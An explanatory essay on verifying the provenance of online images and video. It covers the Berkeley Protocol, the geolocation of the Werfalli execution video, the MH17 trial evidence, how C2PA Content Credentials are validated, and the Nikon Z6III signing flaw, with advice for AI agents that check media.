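Archivists were late to study AI-generated images. Bushey (2023) reviewed the literature in *AI-Generated Images as an Emergent Record Format* and found that archival and record-keeping knowledge about them was lacking. The gap still existed in October 2026, when a talk at the IASA-BAAC Conference, a meeting of audiovisual archivists, described staff who have to validate the provenance and authenticity of their collections without established standards. InterPARES is now in its fifth phase, which Duranti (2025), in *AI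 for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*, describes as mainly about using AI to keep public records available and trustworthy.

Murray and Sternfeld give the example of an archivist who receives a photojournalist's pictures of a newsworthy event and has to find out whether AI has altered them in a way that distorts what happened. They propose protecting files at three stages. The first is recording metadata when someone creates the file, which is too late to do for pictures that already exist. The other two are documenting every later change, including changes by AI tools, and guaranteeing authenticity when a user opens the file.

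They also note that provenance held by an archive "does not travel well", a problem archives had before generative AI. It stays accurate inside the archive, but platforms strip it or separate it from the picture, so users downstream can't see it. This happened to the bus station photograph. Content Credentials are one attempt to attach the history to the file. Library of Congress (2025) reports that its group on the subject is working out how the system could record the actions that matter for digital preservation.

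Murray and Sternfeld warn that provenance data such as a creator's identity, the time and the coordinates can endanger people once it circulates outside the archive. The woman who filmed the police charge may have removed these details to protect herself. An agent that treats missing metadata as suspicious would penalise her for doing so, and one that publishes recovered metadata could expose her.

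The Trust in Archives Initiative (2026) has published a toolkit that aims to draw clearer boundaries between AI restoration and generative alteration. The Archival Producers Alliance leads the initiative, according to the University of Reading's *film archives and ai new initiative*. Such boundaries would help an agent that finds a sharpened, colourised version of an old photograph. The agent could still use that version as an illustration, but should cite the unrestored scan if the claim depends on a detail such as a face or a uniform, since the software may have invented it.

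Murray and Sternfeld also discuss letting agents query an archive directly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to other systems. With an MCP server for the Rijksmuseum, for example, an agent can look up a work's ownership history and retrieve an image from the museum's own data instead of from elsewhere on the web. They expect this to produce accurate provenance much more often, but they report no test of it.

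This would put fewer steps between the archive and the reader, but the agent would have to trust the server developer's code as well as the museum. Individuals built the Rijksmuseum server and a similar one for the Smithsonian from open data, apparently without the museums' formal endorsement. An agent that uses either server should therefore name it in its answer and, if possible, check the result against the museum's own website.

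## The Berkeley Protocol for collecting online video as evidence

War crimes investigators often work with videos that have none of the history an archivist relies on. A stranger uploads a clip, the platform strips its metadata, and the investigators don't know who filmed it. An agent that finds a video through a web search has the same problem. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center, explains how to collect and check such material so that a court can use it, perhaps years later. OHCHR (2022) published a final edition.

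International investigators depend on online material because they often can't reach the scene. They may start work long after the events, a government may refuse them entry, and most have no police powers in the country concerned. Before the Berkeley Protocol appeared in 2020, UN missions, campaign groups and courts collected this material in a largely ad hoc way, so a prosecutor could end up with a video and no record of where it came from. The Protocol sets out common methods and avoids recommending particular software, since tools change. Its standards may be stricter than those journalists usually apply.

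### The investigation cycle

The Protocol divides an investigation into six phases:

1. Online inquiry: search for material and monitor known sources.
2. Preliminary assessment: decide whether an item is worth collecting.
3. Collection: capture it from the web.
4. Preservation: store it so that it stays retrievable and unchanged.
5. Verification: check the source, the file and the content.
6. Investigative analysis: interpret the item alongside the other evidence and look for gaps.

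The gaps lead to new searches, so investigators may go through the cycle many times.

Investigators collect online videos before fully verifying them because the videos can disappear. Platforms are especially likely to remove graphic footage, which may also be the best evidence of a crime. If removal seems likely, the Protocol advises saving the most reliable known version and then looking for an earlier or better one. An agent that fully verifies a video before saving it could vouch for footage it can no longer produce. The preliminary assessment limits how much investigators save. They should collect only what serves a purpose they can state, so that they don't needlessly store other people's faces and personal details.

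For each search, investigators also write down the question, the search terms, the search engines and how they reached anything useful, but not every result. They list known facts separately from assumptions. Testers gave Gemini a photograph of Kyiv and told it the photograph was from the Los Angeles fires. Separate lists would have helped Gemini, because "Los Angeles" would have gone on the list of assumptions.

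### The capture record

The Protocol lists eight things to capture with an online item. Each can help to answer a different question later:

| What to capture | What it can show later |
|---|---|
| Web address | Which page the clip came from |
| Page source (the HTML code) | Details that the visible page leaves out, such as links and sometimes an upload time |
| Full-page image, with date and time | What a visitor saw, including the caption and account name |
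| The media file | What the clip contains, in the best quality the investigator could get |
| Metadata | The uploader's account, the upload time and any location tag, as a device or platform recorded them |
| Context, such as comments and the uploader's profile | How people presented or disputed the clip |
| Collection data: who captured it, when and from which IP address | Who can answer for the capture, and that the clip existed by then |
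| Hash | Whether the stored file has changed since someone computed the hash |

The first three items are the minimum for providing evidence in court. They aren't enough for a video, because a full-page image preserves only one frame. An agent whose web tool returns only text can't meet this minimum, and its record should show which items are missing.

The whole record comes from the collector, who could have forged it. An agent can reduce this risk by asking a public web archive to save the page too, so that a second party holds a copy.

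A hash taken at collection can't show what happened to the file before then. If the uploader had already cut the first 20 seconds, the hash of the shortened file will still match ten years later. In its chapter on preservation, the Protocol uses "authenticity" to mean only that an item has not changed since collection, and it notes in a footnote that lawyers use the word differently. An agent that tells a reader "the video's authenticity is confirmed by its hash" would confuse the two meanings.

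The Protocol's collection form includes a list of the captured files' hashes and a hash of that list. If anyone changes a file, its hash no longer matches the list, and if they update the list to match, the list's own hash changes. One short value can therefore be used to detect a change to any file in the package. But someone who controls the files, the list and that value can replace all three, so a copy of the value should be kept elsewhere, for instance in the agent's published answer.

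### Checking the source, the file and the content

Source analysis begins with finding out who filmed the video, since someone else may have posted it. Investigators read the account's other posts to check, for example, whether someone who reports from a country appears to be there. They also look for ties to a party in the conflict, including financial ones. A video can usually still serve as evidence if its author is unknown, because investigators can authenticate it in other ways.

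In technical analysis, investigators examine the file for signs of editing and read any metadata. If a platform has re-encoded the video, the metadata may describe the new file instead of the original, so a "creation date" could be the date of the upload.

Content analysis compares what the video shows with facts that someone can check independently, such as the shape of a building or the weather that day. If the street in a clip is dry but it rained all day on the date in the caption, the caption is probably wrong. Geolocation means working out where someone filmed a video, and chronolocation means working out when. The Protocol urges special caution about identifying people from their features, which usually takes a trained forensic expert. An agent that matches a face in a clip to a profile picture is making this kind of identification without the training.

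#### Locating and dating an execution video

A video posted on Facebook on 23 July 2017 shows the killing of 20 hooded prisoners in a sandy area near Benghazi, Libya. Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a commander in the Al-Saiqa Brigade, reads from a document and gives the order to fire. Bellingcat's *How a Werfalli Execution Site Was Geolocated* (2017) explains how the group's investigators found the place.

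The investigators had little to work with. Some buildings appear in the distance for less than a second, and part of the video shows a fence. The rest is sand, two tracks, a few low hills and some bushes. The investigators joined frames into a panorama to see where these features were in relation to one another.

A Twitter user suggested the south-west of Benghazi because the sand was greyer than elsewhere. That area has a Chinese-built housing project, abandoned in 2011, whose unfinished concrete blocks looked like the buildings in the video, but there were hundreds of them. The Facebook account had posted earlier videos from the same project, and one, from 12 June, showed a long fence. The investigators followed the fence south on satellite images until they reached an open area where the tracks, bushes and hill matched the execution video.

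They then used the location to work out the time of day. The shadows in the video are long, so the sun was low, as it is in the early morning and the evening. Low sun casts shadows westward in the morning and eastward in the evening, so an investigator has to know which way the camera faced to tell the two apart. Here it faced south, so the shadows falling to the right of the picture pointed west. That meant early morning, and Bellingcat estimated 6:37.

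To establish the date, they compared satellite images of the spot from 11, 14 and 17 July. The ground was clear in the first two images, but the third showed about 15 dark spots, very likely blood, exactly where the prisoners had fallen. This fits Al-Werfalli's statement in the video that the sentence will be carried out "today 17/07/2017".

The satellite images are strong evidence because they came from a company with no connection to the video. But Bellingcat slightly overstates what they show when it writes that the changes between them "strongly" indicate that Al-Werfalli commanded the execution. The images support the place and date, but only the video shows who gave the order.

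### Finding the earliest copy

Bellingcat at first said the Facebook user might have filmed the events. The user replied that he had only reshared the execution video from an earlier source, and Bellingcat removed the claim. This didn't affect the finding about the location, because the user's other videos had only suggested where to look, and the tracks and bushes would match no matter who filmed the execution.

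The Berkeley Protocol uses the phrase "first copy found online" rather than "first copy online" because someone may have deleted an earlier post, or the clip may have passed through private messages before anyone made it public.

Investigators typically look for earlier copies by taking several still frames from a clip and running each through more than one reverse image search. Searches in the local language and script find posts that an English query would miss. A repost may carry a watermark or another account's name, which points to an earlier copy. A longer or sharper version is often closer to the original, because copying tends to shorten and blur a clip, but software can now sharpen a poor copy, so quality is only a hint. An investigator can also write to the uploader. This falls outside the Protocol, which covers only publicly available material, but in Bellingcat's case the uploader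 corrected the mistake.

A video can't have been filmed later than the date its earliest copy was posted. The International Criminal Court's *Warrant of Arrest* (2017) for Al-Werfalli appears to use dates this way. It describes seven filmed incidents, the first of which was posted on Facebook on 3 June 2016, and it dates that killing "on or before" 3 June. The date on an ordinary web page is weaker evidence than the date of a post, because the publisher could have added the video to an older page.

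### Many pages, one source

The Berkeley Protocol includes circular reporting among the problems that can make online information look more reliable than it is. For example, a local news site might embed a clip from an anonymous account, two larger sites might report it and cite the local one, and the local site might then add that "international media have confirmed the video". A reader would find three articles that appear to support one another, but all three depend on the anonymous account.

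Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a report of it is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the chance to 75%. Three reports from people who each checked for themselves raise it to about 96%. If two of the three copied the first, the chance stays at 75%, no matter how many more copies appear.

Several websites may rely on the same source, so an agent has to check where the information on each page came from. Copies of a video often share the same first and last frames, the same crop or the same mistake in the caption. Footage of the event from another angle is much better support if it came from someone else. A record made for another purpose, like the satellite images of Benghazi, is also much better support.

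Reports about the Al-Werfalli warrant illustrate why the number of pages making a claim is a poor guide to its accuracy. Bellingcat wrote that the International Criminal Court relied solely on social media evidence. The Irish Times' *Social media evidence a game-changer in war crimes trial* and *Social Media Content Used as Evidence in ICC Arrest Warrant*, by the barristers' group 9BR Chambers, made the same claim. But the warrant lists other evidence, including witness interviews, internal orders and reports by international organisations. Mehandru and Koenig's *Open Source Evidence and the International Criminal Court* more accurately describes the warrant as based "heavily" on social media. Whether or not the three mistaken accounts copied one another, an agent that went with the majority would repeat their error, which it could avoid by reading the warrant.

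### How courts have treated such videos

The warrant is weak evidence that online video can survive a challenge. Judges issued it on 15 August 2017, two weeks after the prosecutor applied, and they needed only "reasonable grounds to believe" that Al-Werfalli had committed the crimes, a much lower standard than a conviction requires. 9BR Chambers pointed out that the judges hadn't explained how anyone verified the videos, and wondered whether such evidence would be enough at the next stage. Opinio Juris' *And So It Begins… Social Media Evidence In An ICC Arrest Warrant* (2017) noted that it wasn't clear whether the brigade or someone else had posted the videos. No court settled these points, because gunmen killed Al-Werfalli in Benghazi in 2021.

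The Irish Times reports that earlier in 2017 a Swedish court convicted a Syrian man of war crimes after accepting as evidence a video of seven men being executed with their hands tied.

The long trial over the downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 was a harder test, because defence lawyers contested the evidence. A missile brought down the airliner over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Photographs and videos appeared to show a Buk missile launcher entering and leaving the area. Lawyers for Oleg Pulatov, one of the four defendants, objected that much of the prosecution's evidence came from or through Ukraine's security service, which had an interest in the outcome. The judges also had to consider whether anyone had manipulated footage and recordings.

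According to the District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022), the judges rejected the objection about the security service's material. The prosecution had stated the material's origin whenever it was used, which encouraged caution and led to further checks. An agent can do the same with a video from an army's press office by saying where it came from and looking for support elsewhere.

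In the District Court of The Hague's *Summary of the day in court* (2022), the judges say they have "no doubt whatsoever" that a Buk missile from a particular farm field hit the plane. They cite several kinds of evidence that pointed to the same field: pictures and videos of the launcher, a protected witness, satellite images, intercepted calls and phone mast data.

A resident of the town of Torez gave investigators the originals of one important item, two photographs of a smoke trail taken from a balcony, along with the camera and memory card. According to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Closing speech day 2* (2021), the metadata put the pictures at 16:25:41 and 16:25:48, about five minutes after the resident heard the explosions. The Netherlands Forensic Institute then examined whether the pictures were authentic. An agent with a copy from the web can't repeat those checks,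 but it can cite them.

The court convicted three of the men in their absence and acquitted Pulatov. Footage of a launcher on a road can help show that it was there, but it doesn't establish what each defendant did. The judges also rejected a rival account from the missile's manufacturer. BBC News' *MH17* says they considered that account falsified and not independently assessed.

### Cost, expertise and AI

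Few organisations can afford everything in the Protocol. It calls for trained staff, secure equipment and long-term storage, and cites experts who recommend keeping at least three copies of all data. Some cases also need specialists in digital forensics or satellite images. The Protocol notes that most organisations would struggle to build their own software, while commercial products cost money and free ones may disappear. Investigators can also suffer secondary trauma from watching violent footage for long periods. Even with help from the public, Bellingcat had located only four of the seven Al-Werfalli sites when it published its article.

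The Protocol allows for differences in resources and working methods. A court or an agent that required everything on the Protocol's list would reject a neighbour's quick screen recording of a shelling, even if the original video had since disappeared.

People film some events less than others, and more money wouldn't fix that. Women in some places share a male relative's phone, poor and rural areas have worse connections, and sexual violence often happens in private. If an agent finds many videos of evictions and none of rape, that is very weak evidence of how common each is.

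An agent with the right tools can save a page, compute the hashes and fill in the collection form in seconds. Finding a fence on a satellite image is much harder, and so is judging whether two reports are independent.

The 2020 text barely covers AI, beyond defining the term in a glossary and warning that algorithms can bias the processing of data. Its cover is a deepfake satellite image, which was a good choice because investigators often rely on satellite images to check other evidence. An agent should get these images from the provider's own archive, not from a post that claims to show one. A forger may also be able to start from a genuine satellite image and generate a video to fit the tracks and bushes, which would make a match like the one in Benghazi less convincing. In *How courts deal with deepfakes and AI?* (2026), the law professor Yvonne McDermott Rees stresses that manipulation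 is not new, although she says that judges face increasingly complex problems with visual evidence.

The Protocol may be revised, but no revision appears to have been published by early December 2026. UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center and InterJust ask practitioners in their *Call for Feedback* where the Protocol falls short and where those who use AI need guidance most. They describe generative AI as already part of many investigators' daily work, and plan to use the answers in future guidance.

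The Protocol requires investigators to understand any automated process they use, and either they or its developers must be able to explain it in court. This rule is difficult to meet with agents, because nobody can yet fully explain why a language model identified a street as being in Benghazi. But if the agent supplies the video frame, the satellite image and a list of matching features, a person can check the conclusion without knowing how the model reached it.

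## What a C2PA Content Credential proves about a file

A Content Credential stores some of an image or video's history in the file itself, with a digital signature that reveals later changes. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which the Linux Foundation hosts. Without a credential, war crimes investigators have to reconstruct an online video's history from other evidence.

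In the specification for version 2.3, C2PA (2026) sets a modest goal. A validator should establish whether statements about a file are "associated with the underlying asset, correctly formed, and free from tampering", without judging whether they are good or bad. The specification also defines authenticity as a set of facts that someone can verify cryptographically as untampered. By this definition, as by the archivists' one, a photograph with a false caption can be authentic, so an agent shouldn't write "C2PA confirms this photo is authentic". (By July 2026 the current version was 2.4.)

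### The parts of a credential

Imagine that a photographer takes a picture of a warehouse fire with a camera that supports the standard. The camera writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the camera's model or a thumbnail of the picture. One assertion must contain a hash of the file, which C2PA calls a hard binding. (The hash skips the bytes that hold the credential, because a credential can't contain a hash of itself.)

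The camera then writes a claim, which lists each assertion with its hash, and signs the claim with its private key, a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which comes with the credential in a certificate. The assertions, claim and signature together make up a manifest, commonly called a "Content Credential".

If someone adds bigger flames to the picture, the file no longer matches the hash in the assertion. If the forger updates that hash, the assertion no longer matches the claim, and if they update the claim, the signature check fails. The hashes in the Berkeley Protocol's collection form work similarly, but anyone who controls the whole package can recompute them. With a Content Credential, the forger would also need the camera's key. Deleting the credential is much easier and leaves an ordinary file.

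The claim sorts assertions into two lists. The signer is responsible for those in the "created" list, while the "gathered" list is for information from elsewhere, such as anything a person typed in. If the camera puts its coordinates in a created assertion, the signer vouches for the location. If the photographer types "arson attack" into a caption field, that belongs in the gathered list, and the signature shows only that nobody has changed the wording since it was signed. The signer isn't responsible for ordinary Exif metadata either, even if the file's hash covers it. An agent should check which list a statement is in before attributing it to the camera.

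When an editor crops the picture, the editing software writes a new manifest with its own hash and signature. The new manifest lists the camera's version as an ingredient, meaning an earlier file used to make the new one, and the software normally copies the camera's manifest into the new file. The most recent manifest is the active one.

Because a platform may strip the manifest from a file, C2PA also allows a soft binding, which identifies a picture by its content instead of its exact bytes. It can be an invisible watermark in the pixels or a fingerprint computed from them, much like those used in reverse image search. A tool can use either to look up a lost manifest if someone stored a copy in an online repository. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) warns that people can sometimes remove or spoof watermarks and that fingerprint matches are only probable. A soft binding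 can link a copy of a picture to the source picture's credential, but it can't show that the copy is unaltered.

### How a tool validates a credential

An agent can validate a credential only if it has a suitable tool and the file itself, since a model's ordinary image input may omit the metadata. C2PA doesn't fix the order of most checks, but one workable order is:

1. Find the manifest. The validator looks inside the file and then for a link to an online copy, which may be in the file's other metadata or the web server's response. If an image contains two separate stores of manifests, the validator treats it as having none.
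2. Check the structure. A standard manifest must have exactly one claim and one hard binding. Every assertion that the claim lists must be present and match its hash, unless a later manifest redacted it, and there must be no unlisted ones.
3. Check the file against the hard binding. If the hashes differ, either someone changed the file or the validator has found the wrong manifest.
4. Check the signature with the public key.
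5. Check the certificate. The validator tries to trace it to a certification authority, an organisation that issues certificates, on its trust list.
6. Check the time-stamp and revocation. A time-stamp is an independent authority's signed statement that the signature existed at a certain time. Revocation means that the issuer has withdrawn the certificate, for instance because someone stole the key.
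7. Read the edit history, including the ingredients' manifests.

The validator has to look for a time-stamp before it finishes checking the certificate. If there is a trusted time-stamp, the certificate only has to have been valid at the time it records. Without one, the credential stops being valid when the certificate expires.

Like the earliest online copy of a video, a time-stamp sets the latest date the camera could have taken the picture. A time from the device's own clock is weaker evidence because the clock may be wrong.

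A hard binding can exclude parts of the file besides the credential, such as ordinary metadata, and the agent shouldn't describe those parts as unchanged. The validator may also skip the online check for revocation, because the query can reveal to an observer which file someone is checking. If it does, the agent doesn't know whether the issuer has revoked the certificate.

The edit history may be incomplete. C2PA recommends that each list of edits declare whether it is complete. Software that processes the file later can also redact some assertions from an earlier manifest, for example to hide a location, but the new claim has to record the redaction. The software can't redact the list of edits or the hard binding.

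### What an agent may write about each result

C2PA calls a manifest "well-formed" if it passes the checks on its contents. It is "valid" if, in addition, its signature verifies, the signing date falls within the certificate's validity period and the validator has not found the certificate revoked. It is "trusted" if the certificate also chains to an authority on the validator's trust list. Whether the file matches its hard binding is a separate result, and the agent needs both that result and the manifest's status.

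| Result | What the agent may write |
|---|---|
| Trusted, and the file matches | "This file matches its Content Credential. The signer's certificate comes from an authority on the C2PA trust list." |
| Trusted only under C2PA's older list | "This file matches its Content Credential, which relies on C2PA's older interim trust list." |
| Valid, and the file matches, but the signer is not on the list | "This file matches its Content Credential, but I could not trace the signer to the C2PA trust list." |
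| The file does not match | "This file does not match the Content Credential I found. Someone may have edited or compressed the file, or the credential may belong to another one." |
| The signature fails, or the certificate had expired or been revoked | "The Content Credential failed validation, so I have not relied on it." |
| The credential is online but unreachable | "The file links to a Content Credential that I could not retrieve." |
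| A watermark or fingerprint leads to a credential | "This copy appears to come from a picture with a Content Credential. I could not confirm that the copy is unaltered." |
| No credential found | "I found no Content Credential in this copy." |
| No validator run | "I did not check for a Content Credential." |

A valid credential from an unknown signer deserves little weight, because a forger can generate a key and put a famous agency's name on the certificate. If validation fails, C2PA advises that tools either hide the manifest's data or show it with a warning not to attribute it to the signer.

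The deployment guidance recommends treating content with "missing or invalid" credentials cautiously. That makes sense for invalid credentials, but a missing credential is practically no evidence that a picture is fake while most genuine pictures lack one. Suppose that 3% of genuine pictures reach an agent with a credential and that no fake ever does. Finding no credential would then raise the probability that a picture is fake from 50% to about 51%. The actual increase is smaller still, because some AI generators also write credentials, and fakes can lose them just as genuine pictures do.

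A missing credential would be informative if a publisher signed everything and the agent got the file directly from that publisher. The British government doesn't sign everything yet. Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, from October 2026, describes a trial on only some of its content.

### A photograph with two credentials, then none

Suppose the warehouse photographer's camera signs the full picture while offline, so it can't obtain a time-stamp. At her news agency, an editor crops out the left third, which shows two fire engines. The editing software validates the camera's credential and records the result. It then adds a manifest that lists the crop, signs the manifest and obtains a time-stamp of 14:40.

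An agent downloads the agency's file. The software's manifest is trusted and the file matches it, so nobody has changed the crop since the software signed it, and the camera took the picture no later than 14:40. The signature on the camera's manifest is also valid. But the camera's hash covers the full picture, which the agent doesn't have, so the agent has to rely on the editing software's record that the crop came from that picture.

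If the camera's manifest contains a thumbnail, the agent can compare it with the cropped image and see the fire engines that were cut out. That would matter if the claim were that nobody came to put out the fire.

Neither credential identifies the agency, because a camera signed one and software signed the other. The agent can identify the publisher because it found the file on the agency's website. It could write: "The agency's photo shows the warehouse on fire. According to its Content Credential, it is a crop of a picture taken with a camera of this model."

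Someone then posts the crop on a social platform with the caption "Rioters burn down factory". The platform compresses the picture and removes both manifests, so a validator finds no credential in the new copy. If the agency had watermarked the picture and stored its manifest in a repository, the agent could use the watermark to find that manifest. Otherwise the agent may find the agency's page through a reverse image search, as happened with the bus station photograph, and can validate the file there.

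If the platform had compressed the picture but left the manifests in place, the validator would have reported a mismatch, because compression changes the hash. A platform can avoid this by adding its own manifest, which records the compression and lists the agency's version as an ingredient. Even then, the credential wouldn't cover the caption about rioters, because the caption is part of the post, not the file.

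### Trust lists and the conformance programme

The C2PA trust list names certification authorities, which may issue certificates only to products that have passed the C2PA conformance programme. C2PA launched the programme in June 2025, and it covers products that write credentials, products that validate them, and the authorities themselves. The certificates use X.509, an existing standard. C2PA (2025) says it preferred to reuse existing standards rather than invent new ones.

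The Content Authenticity Initiative promotes the C2PA standard and supplies free software for it. Its guide, *C2PA conformance program*, describes how applicants sign a legal agreement, submit evidence such as diagrams of their product's security, and answer questions from the programme's staff. C2PA's deployment guidance calls the result "an independent signal". That description may be a little generous to the early listings, because Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) reports that participants in the first phase had to declare for themselves that they met the requirements.

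The programme has two assurance levels, and level 2 has stricter security requirements. A higher level means more confidence that what the product signs reflects its intended behaviour. The certificate records the level, so an agent's tool can read it. A particular phone may have a lower level than the maximum for its model. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach level 2, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*.

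Before the programme existed, C2PA's verification website used an interim trust list. C2PA stopped adding entries to that list on 1 January 2026. Certificates already on it work until they expire, and a file signed while its certificate was valid will always count as valid under the older rules. But validators don't have to apply those rules, so the same photograph from 2025 could be "trusted" in one tool and only "valid" in another.

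Validators can also let users add their own signers or authorities. An agent should record which list its tool used, and the standard provides a field for this in the validation results.

### What a trusted credential leaves open

If a photographer paid someone to set fire to a pile of pallets, the credential on the picture would be just as valid as if the fire had been accidental. She could also photograph a screen showing an AI-generated fire. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* uses 3D information to check whether the camera captured a three-dimensional subject or a flat image on a screen. The check can't detect a staged fire, because burning pallets are three-dimensional too. As of December 2026, the service supports only still images.

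The caption on a file may also be false, and a Content Credential can sometimes reveal this. A created assertion that records the location could show that a photograph was taken in a different city from the one in its caption, and a trusted time-stamp from 2023 would show that footage presented as new is old. But no assertion about a camera can establish who started a fire that appears in the image, or why.

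Checking the signer's certificate against the trust list shows that it comes from an approved authority, which should mean that the product met certain requirements. The person who used the product may still lie, and the product itself may fail. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) shows an AI-made image that validates as a photograph from a phone camera app at the highest assurance level. C2PA's *FAQs* therefore go too far in saying that faking a credential would require breaking current cryptographic standards.

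A trusted credential is good evidence that a file has not been altered since it was signed, and useful evidence about the device or software that produced it. Of the four questions an agent has to settle, it mostly resolves integrity and helps with identity. The agent still has to check the caption and the claim.

### How many products write or keep credentials

By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed the conformance programme, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest, according to C2PA's deployment guidance. These figures exclude products that write credentials without having passed through the programme, and they don't measure how many pictures on the web have a credential.

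The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* says that the Pixel 10 made credentials available to millions of people and that Sony's PXW-Z300 brought them to professional video cameras. It also reports that the initiative has more than 6,000 members, though members aren't required to sign their photographs. OpenAI's Sora, an AI generator, can write credentials too.

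Platforms may not keep or display a file's credential after it is uploaded. C2PA names LinkedIn, YouTube and the US military media archive DVIDS as platforms that display credentials. In a test published in October 2025, Washington Post reporters uploaded a Sora video with a Content Credential to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real.

One video can't show how each platform treats every format, and platforms may have changed since. C2PA (2026) announced on 28 July that TikTok had joined its steering committee, which suggests TikTok is committed to the standard but doesn't show that uploaded files keep their manifests. For now, an agent that needs a credential should look for the file on the publisher's site before checking copies on social media.

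### Marking rules in the EU and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable form. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty was to apply from 2 August 2026. Later that month, Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, wrote that the EU's rules had forced Anthropic to watermark AI-generated text.

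The article doesn't prescribe C2PA or any other technology. Its duties apply to providers and users of AI systems, so it doesn't directly require platforms to preserve the marks on uploaded pictures. It also doesn't require photographs from cameras to be marked.

California does regulate platforms, through AB 853, an October 2025 amendment to its AI Transparency Act. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard and let users inspect it. They also may not knowingly strip this data, to the extent that keeping it is technically feasible. Manufacturers must give users the option to record provenance data on new cameras and phones produced for sale in the state from 2028. Large AI providers must mark their own output from 2 August 2026, a duty that AB 853 postponed.

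If the platform rules take effect on schedule, agents should find more credentials on social media in 2027. The rules can't restore credentials that platforms have already removed, and a person can still remove the credentials from a file before uploading it.

### Privacy and exclusion

Information that helps an agent trace a picture can also identify the photographer. Masnick recounts a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS about a documentary filmmaker whose production software writes credentials. Her distributors require the software, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. She then films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to give it to reporters anonymously. She hasn't used AI, but a credential in the footage might reveal who she is.

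C2PA's main reply, in its FAQs, is that the core standard doesn't support attribution to individuals or organisations, in order to protect privacy. Version 2.0 removed named people from the standard in January 2024. But some groups are developing extensions that allow attribution, which C2PA says are for cases where people understand the risks. The filmmaker may not understand them if she saw only a registration form. A credential can also identify someone without naming them, for example by including the coordinates of their home.

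C2PA's specification also "strongly" encourages developers to let creators choose whether to include certain data, and it allows redaction. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy Identity and Trust in C2PA* objects that actual products could override these protections. It adds that the possible harms listed in C2PA's own analysis include people losing control of personal information and others using the system to suppress speech. The objection seems right to me, since encouragement doesn't bind developers and redaction helps only people who know the data is there.

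The filmmaker's safest option may be to strip the whole credential, but World Privacy Forum warns that the absence of C2PA metadata can itself count against a file. It would also count against a file from a witness whose old phone can't sign anything. In response to worries about access, C2PA says that the standard is free to use, that companies can implement it without joining the coalition, and that cameras can sign offline. These answers don't help the witness with the old phone, though they are good ones for a small camera maker or software developer, who may still have to pay a certification authority for certificates.

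An agent shouldn't treat footage as less credible because its provenance data is missing, and it shouldn't publish details that could expose the person who filmed it. The agent can still use a name or coordinates in a credential to check the caption.

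## The Nikon failure and Microsoft's analysis of provenance signals

On 27 August 2025 a firmware update made the Z6III the first Nikon camera to write Content Credentials. Nikon offered the feature mainly to media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust in their work. Eight days after the update, the company confirmed that the feature had a fault.

The photographer Adam Horshack discovered that the Nikon Z6III would sign pictures it hadn't taken. Its multiple exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one, accepted a picture from a camera with no signing function. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reports that everything visible in Horshack's first test picture came from the other camera. The combined picture still passed verification in the Content Authenticity Initiative's online tool.

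Horshack later got the Z6III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, the signed image was an exact digital copy of the AI-generated picture, not a photograph of a screen. The flaw would have worked just as well with a plausible picture of a riot.

Without breaking the cryptography, Horshack got the camera to sign a false account of where the picture came from. The hashes matched and the signature was correct.

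### Suspension and revocation

Nikon first suspended the service, which stopped new users from getting certificates. Cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing pictures until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud service, which deleted the certificate. Later in September, Nikon emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. The credentials on existing pictures, including genuine ones, could no longer serve as proof of provenance.

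Common validation tools nevertheless kept accepting the signed fakes. Revoking a certificate doesn't change files already signed with it, so a validator has to look up the certificate's status, and these tools didn't do that by default. When Horshack forced the check, his pictures failed validation. He asked the developers of c2patool, a free validator, to make the check its default.

A validator can look up a certificate's status by querying the issuer when someone checks the file, or by reading a status report that the signer obtained earlier and attached to the credential. An attached report from 30 August would still list a Nikon certificate as good, because Nikon hadn't revoked any certificates by then.

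A sensible reason to allow attached reports is that, under C2PA's security guidance, a credential can remain valid after the signer's certificate is revoked, and a revocation can be limited to signatures from certain times. If a thief steals a photographer's key in 2027, her pictures from 2025 should keep their credentials. But the Nikon flaw existed from the first day, so the revocation had to cover every signature.

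In late November 2026, the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Settings reference* for its validation library still listed the live query as off by default. Turning on the basic setting, `ocsp_fetch`, may not produce a live answer, because the library uses an attached report if there is one. A second setting, `ocsp_fetch_should_override`, makes the library query the issuer first.

Google (2026) has published the code of a validator that makes no live queries. It reads any attached reports, and if they don't establish a certificate's status, it records the check as skipped and continues. According to a comment in the code, a certificate passes if its status is "good or unknown".

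Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) reported on 25 August that the authenticity service was "still disabled" a year later. Nikon doesn't appear to have announced the service's return by early December 2026. PetaPixel had suggested two fairly simple repairs: the camera could refuse unsigned pictures in multiple exposure mode, or not sign multiple exposures at all. A harder problem is that some owners may never install the repaired firmware, so Nikon also needs a way to stop their cameras from signing.

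### What an agent should learn from the Nikon case

An agent that validates a credential should ask the issuer whether the certificate is still valid, and read that result separately from the overall verdict. If the validation tool skipped this check, the agent could write, "This file matches a Content Credential from a Nikon Z6III, but I did not check whether the certificate is still valid."

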